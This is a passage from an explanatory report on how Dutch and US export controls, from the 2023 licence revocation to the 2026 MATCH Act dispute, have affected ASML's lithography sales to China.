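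The Dutch government has since become much more willing to refuse the United States in public. In November 2026 it formally rejected the MATCH Act, an American bill to tighten chip export rules, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the bill could leave ASML unable to do business in China at all, and that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026).

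## What did the revocation change for Chinese chipmakers?

The revocation alone changed little for Chinese chipmaking as a whole. It stopped a few deliveries at the end of a half-year in which China imported more than $4 billion worth of lithography machines. The refusal of new licences from January 2024 had a larger effect because it cut off the NXT:2000i and all later models. Still, the customers who lost machines could not easily replace them, since ASML had probably shipped only a handful of machines that precise to China.

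### Share prices and a protest

On 2 January 2024, the first trading day after ASML's disclosure, SMIC's shares fell by as much as 3 per cent in Hong Kong, Bloomberg reported. Hua Hong Semiconductor, another Chinese chipmaker, fell by as much as 2.8 per cent. ASML's shares fell by up to 1.8 per cent in early Amsterdam trading and were little changed by 9:32. They closed 2.5 per cent down at €664.30, according to Reuters' *ASML shares dip after Netherlands pulls licence for some China exports* (2024). Three weeks later they stood at €707.10, up 3.7 per cent for the month, according to Business Day's *Record chip orders for ASML but outlook for 2024 remains same* (2024).

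ASML did not say which customers lost machines, and neither Bloomberg nor Reuters named any. Reuters mentioned SMIC only as a known ASML customer. Share prices don't identify the buyers either, because SMIC and Hua Hong shares fell by almost the same amount, as they would if investors didn't know who the buyers were.

The Chinese foreign ministry criticised the United States more harshly than the Netherlands. It called the American intervention "hegemony", while its spokesman, Wang Wenbin, asked the Netherlands to protect the two countries' common interests and keep supply chains stable.

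### What arrived anyway

China imported $3.7 billion of lithography machines between July and November 2023, more than five times as much as before, according to Chinese customs data. In December, imports from the Netherlands alone rose by almost 1,000 per cent from a year earlier to $1.1 billion, according to AJOT. The percentage is so large partly because imports in December 2022 were only about $100 million, roughly the price of one NXT:2050i.

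At the exchange rate of the time, $1.1 billion was about €1 billion, enough for 11 to 13 machines at €80 million to €90 million each. The shipments must have included many cheaper models, so China probably received more machines than that in December, but fewer of the newest ones.

ASML's sales show the same surge. China's share rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 24 per cent in the second and 46 per cent in the third. It was still 39 per cent in the fourth, when the Dutch government partly revoked the licence, according to Fortune (2024).

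Published figures for China's share of ASML's sales over the whole year differ, probably because they count different things. TechNode (2024), citing the Chinese news outlet Jiemian, gives 29 per cent, just behind Taiwan, while TechPowerUp quotes 26.3 per cent of total net sales from ASML's annual report. *EUV orders jump at ASML* (2024), an article on the trade site Optics.org, reports that ASML sold €6.4 billion of goods to China that year, three times as much as in 2022. That is 23 per cent of its total revenue of €27.6 billion, so the €6.4 billion and the 29 per cent very likely cover machines alone. The 26.3 per cent works out at about €7.3 billion, which would leave some €900 million for servicing, parts and upgrades.

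Bloomberg attributed the surge to Chinese companies stockpiling before the restrictions. In ASML's annual report, Wennink instead attributed it to a backlog of Chinese orders. Chinese customers had received far fewer machines than they ordered in the previous two years because ASML could not build enough for everyone. When customers elsewhere postponed deliveries in 2023, often because their factories were not ready, ASML used the spare machines to fill the backlog.

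Wennink's account probably explains more of the total. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that the Dutch and American restrictions would have affected only 10 to 15 per cent of the company's 2023 sales to China. Chinese buyers could therefore expect to keep buying most of the same equipment in 2024, so the Dutch deadline gave them little direct reason to hurry. They may still have rushed because they feared wider rules, which followed within nine months.

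Dassen's percentage also lets us estimate how many high-precision machines China received. Ten to 15 per cent of €6.4 billion is €640 million to €960 million, or 7 to 12 machines at NXT:2050i prices. The estimate is loose because the sum includes some older machines for advanced plants, and the NXT:2000i may have cost less. The revocation stopped at least two machines and perhaps about five. That is small compared with a single month's imports, but it could be a large fraction of the most precise machines China would otherwise have received that year.

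### No more licences after December

Customers whose machines had not shipped by the December deadline lost them for the foreseeable future. ASML's annual report dates the revocation to "the end of 2023", when the licence had only weeks left, and the company did not expect to receive another.

From 1 January, every other Chinese buyer of the NXT:2000i and later models was in the same position. Dassen expected the October 2023 US rules to keep "a handful" of Chinese plants from getting the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i too. ASML thought the combined restrictions would affect 10 to 15 per cent of its China sales in 2024. TechNode reported this as an expected fall in sales of that size, but a customer who cannot buy an NXT:2050i may buy an NXT:1980i instead, and ASML then loses much less than the full price.

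Stewart Randall, a chip analyst in Shanghai at the consultancy Intralink, told Reuters that Chinese customers would have to find other ways to get such equipment, cope with lower yields "and perhaps buy more equipment". Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. A less precise machine can lower the yield, which raises the cost of each chip without making it impossible to produce. As a hypothetical example, suppose a plant wants 60,000 working chips a month and fits 100 on each wafer. At a yield of 80 per cent, it must process 750 wafers. If poorer overlay cuts the yield to 50 per cent, it must process 1,200, which requires 60 per cent more exposures, as well as more materials and other machines.

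A plant's loss depended on what it made. A factory producing older kinds of chip could buy a machine from the NXT:1980 series instead, the latest of which processes more wafers an hour than the NXT:2050i. An advanced logic plant had needed an American licence for those older models since November 2023, so a delivery under ASML's Dutch licence was its last realistic chance to buy a new immersion machine from the company. Washington's interest in the revocation suggests that it affected advanced logic plants. If it did, the few machines involved mattered more than their number implies.

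### Advanced chips from machines already in China

Neither the revocation nor the refusal of licences affected the machines that Chinese plants already had. *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* (The Economist, July 2026) reports that China has hundreds of ASML's DUV machines, and that SMIC and Huawei now use them with multiple patterning to make logic chips below 7 nm, which previously required EUV.

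The Economist gives the two companies too much credit for pioneering the technique, since GlobalFoundries had designed a 7 nm process for DUV years earlier. What is new is going below 7 nm this way, which costs more than EUV and produces more errors. The article does not specify which ASML models the companies use, so we cannot tell how much a few extra NXT:2050i or NXT:2100i machines would have helped. Their better overlay would certainly have been useful for so many exposures.

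The main American worry is about chips for artificial intelligence. The Economist reports that some American experts believe multiple patterning could let China make the millions of advanced chips it needs to catch up. This is a forecast, and there is evidence that Chinese production still falls well short of demand. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that people were smuggling computers with the company's chips into China. There would be little reason to smuggle them if Chinese factories could supply enough chips of similar quality.

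China is also trying to build its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in Shenzhen early that year. The prototype emitted extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government wants it to produce working chips by 2028. Most industry experts consider that target unrealistic, though they concede that the project is moving faster than they expected. According to Silicon Canals' *ASML in Veldhoven ships each EUV lithography machine in roughly 250 crates*, the mirrors are the hardest part to copy, because the German company Carl Zeiss took decades to learn how to polish them.

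ASML's executives have used China's progress to argue against further restrictions, but their statements seem to conflict. In October 2026 the chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that Chinese lithography companies were no competitive threat because they had made little progress and lacked motivation, according to the Chinese business publication Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). In the same month Dassen repeated Wennink's old warning that limiting ASML's sales would push Chinese rivals to develop their own machines faster. The two statements can both be true if Chinese companies lack motivation because ASML still sells them good machines. ASML profits from those sales, but that does not make the argument wrong.

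Servicing may now matter more than new sales. A machine that aligns patterns to within a nanometre or two needs regular calibration, replacement parts and software support. If ASML withdrew all three, the machines would keep running at first, but their alignment accuracy, or overlay, would probably get worse, and advanced production would suffer first. A halt to servicing could therefore reduce China's existing capacity, which refusing to sell new machines cannot do.

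### The Netherlands takes over the older machines

In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its licence requirement to the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (Staatscourant, 2024) adds a second category of immersion machine to the order and uses the same overlay limits as the American rules of October 2023.

As written, the Dutch requirement is broader than the American one, which covered only plants making advanced logic chips. Even a Chinese plant making simple chips needs Dutch approval for an NXT:1980i. The annex also covers specially designed parts and the software for using the machines, which gives the Dutch government some control over servicing.

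The trade minister, Reinette Klever, said that technological advances had made exports of this equipment riskier. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), officials would judge each application separately, "so this is not an export ban". The ministry expected nine applications at first and five a year afterwards. It also promised that existing licences would stay valid for their full term, but it kept the power to revoke them, a power it had very likely used in 2023.

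ASML's business in China did not shrink in the following year. China accounted for about a third of the company's revenue in 2025, a larger share than in 2023. It was ASML's largest market in the last quarter of 2025, with 36 per cent of machine sales. Its share then fell to 19 per cent in the first quarter of 2026.

Silicon Canals attributes that drop to export controls but doesn't identify a new one. Growth in ASML's sales elsewhere is at least part of the reason. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026, and Quell reports that demand for AI chips lifted the company's third-quarter sales to a record €11.7 billion. A fifth of that would be €2.3 billion, which is more than the average of €1.8 billion a quarter that ASML sold to China in 2023, the year of the rush.

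### A bill to replace asking with ordering

In late 2023, the US government had to ask for a halt to the shipments because its own rules did not cover the machines. In April 2026, a bipartisan group in Congress introduced a bill that would cover them. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would block sales of DUV machines to China and restrict servicing, spare parts and software support for those already there.

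Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching controls. If they did not, the United States would apply its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to foreign products made with American technology. Having less than the minimum share of American content, which kept the NXT:2050i outside US law in 2023, would no longer exempt it.

Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official who now runs a research firm, told The Economist, "I don't support asking the companies nicely not to do this." The events of 2023 partly support this view, since sales to China surged despite an understanding that American officials had expected to limit them. But the Dutch government was also willing to withdraw permission for particular shipments without an American law compelling it.

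Dutch ministers object mainly to the bill's reach beyond American borders. In November 2026 the foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). A week later Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far". The Dutch government has also said that Washington was inconsistent in wanting to stop sales of older DUV machines while agreeing to let Nvidia sell China the H200, an AI chip that only recent EUV machines can make.

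Estimates of the cost to ASML vary widely. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk, which is nearly all of the company's annual sales in China. Analysts at the investment firm Quilter Cheviot expect a broad DUV ban to reduce revenue by only about 5 per cent. They may be assuming that ASML could sell many of the machines to other customers, which is plausible while demand exceeds what it can build.

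Beijing could punish ASML for complying with American export controls, because it has introduced regulations that let it penalise foreign companies for doing so. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July that Beijing had also denounced the plan to put the MATCH Act and two other export-control measures into the annual US defence bill.

The bill came closer to passing on 3 December 2026, when Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the defence bill. Faisal writes that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. Negotiators had by then softened the servicing ban, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. This concession is limited for Chinese chipmakers, because a government can quickly withdraw permission, as the Dutch government did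 with ASML's 2023 licences.

The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, then announced a direct appeal to Congress, and Sjoerdsma arranged an urgent trip to Washington, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026). On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the bill was too broad and might miss the defence package. He still expected enough support in Congress to keep restricting China's access to advanced chip technology.
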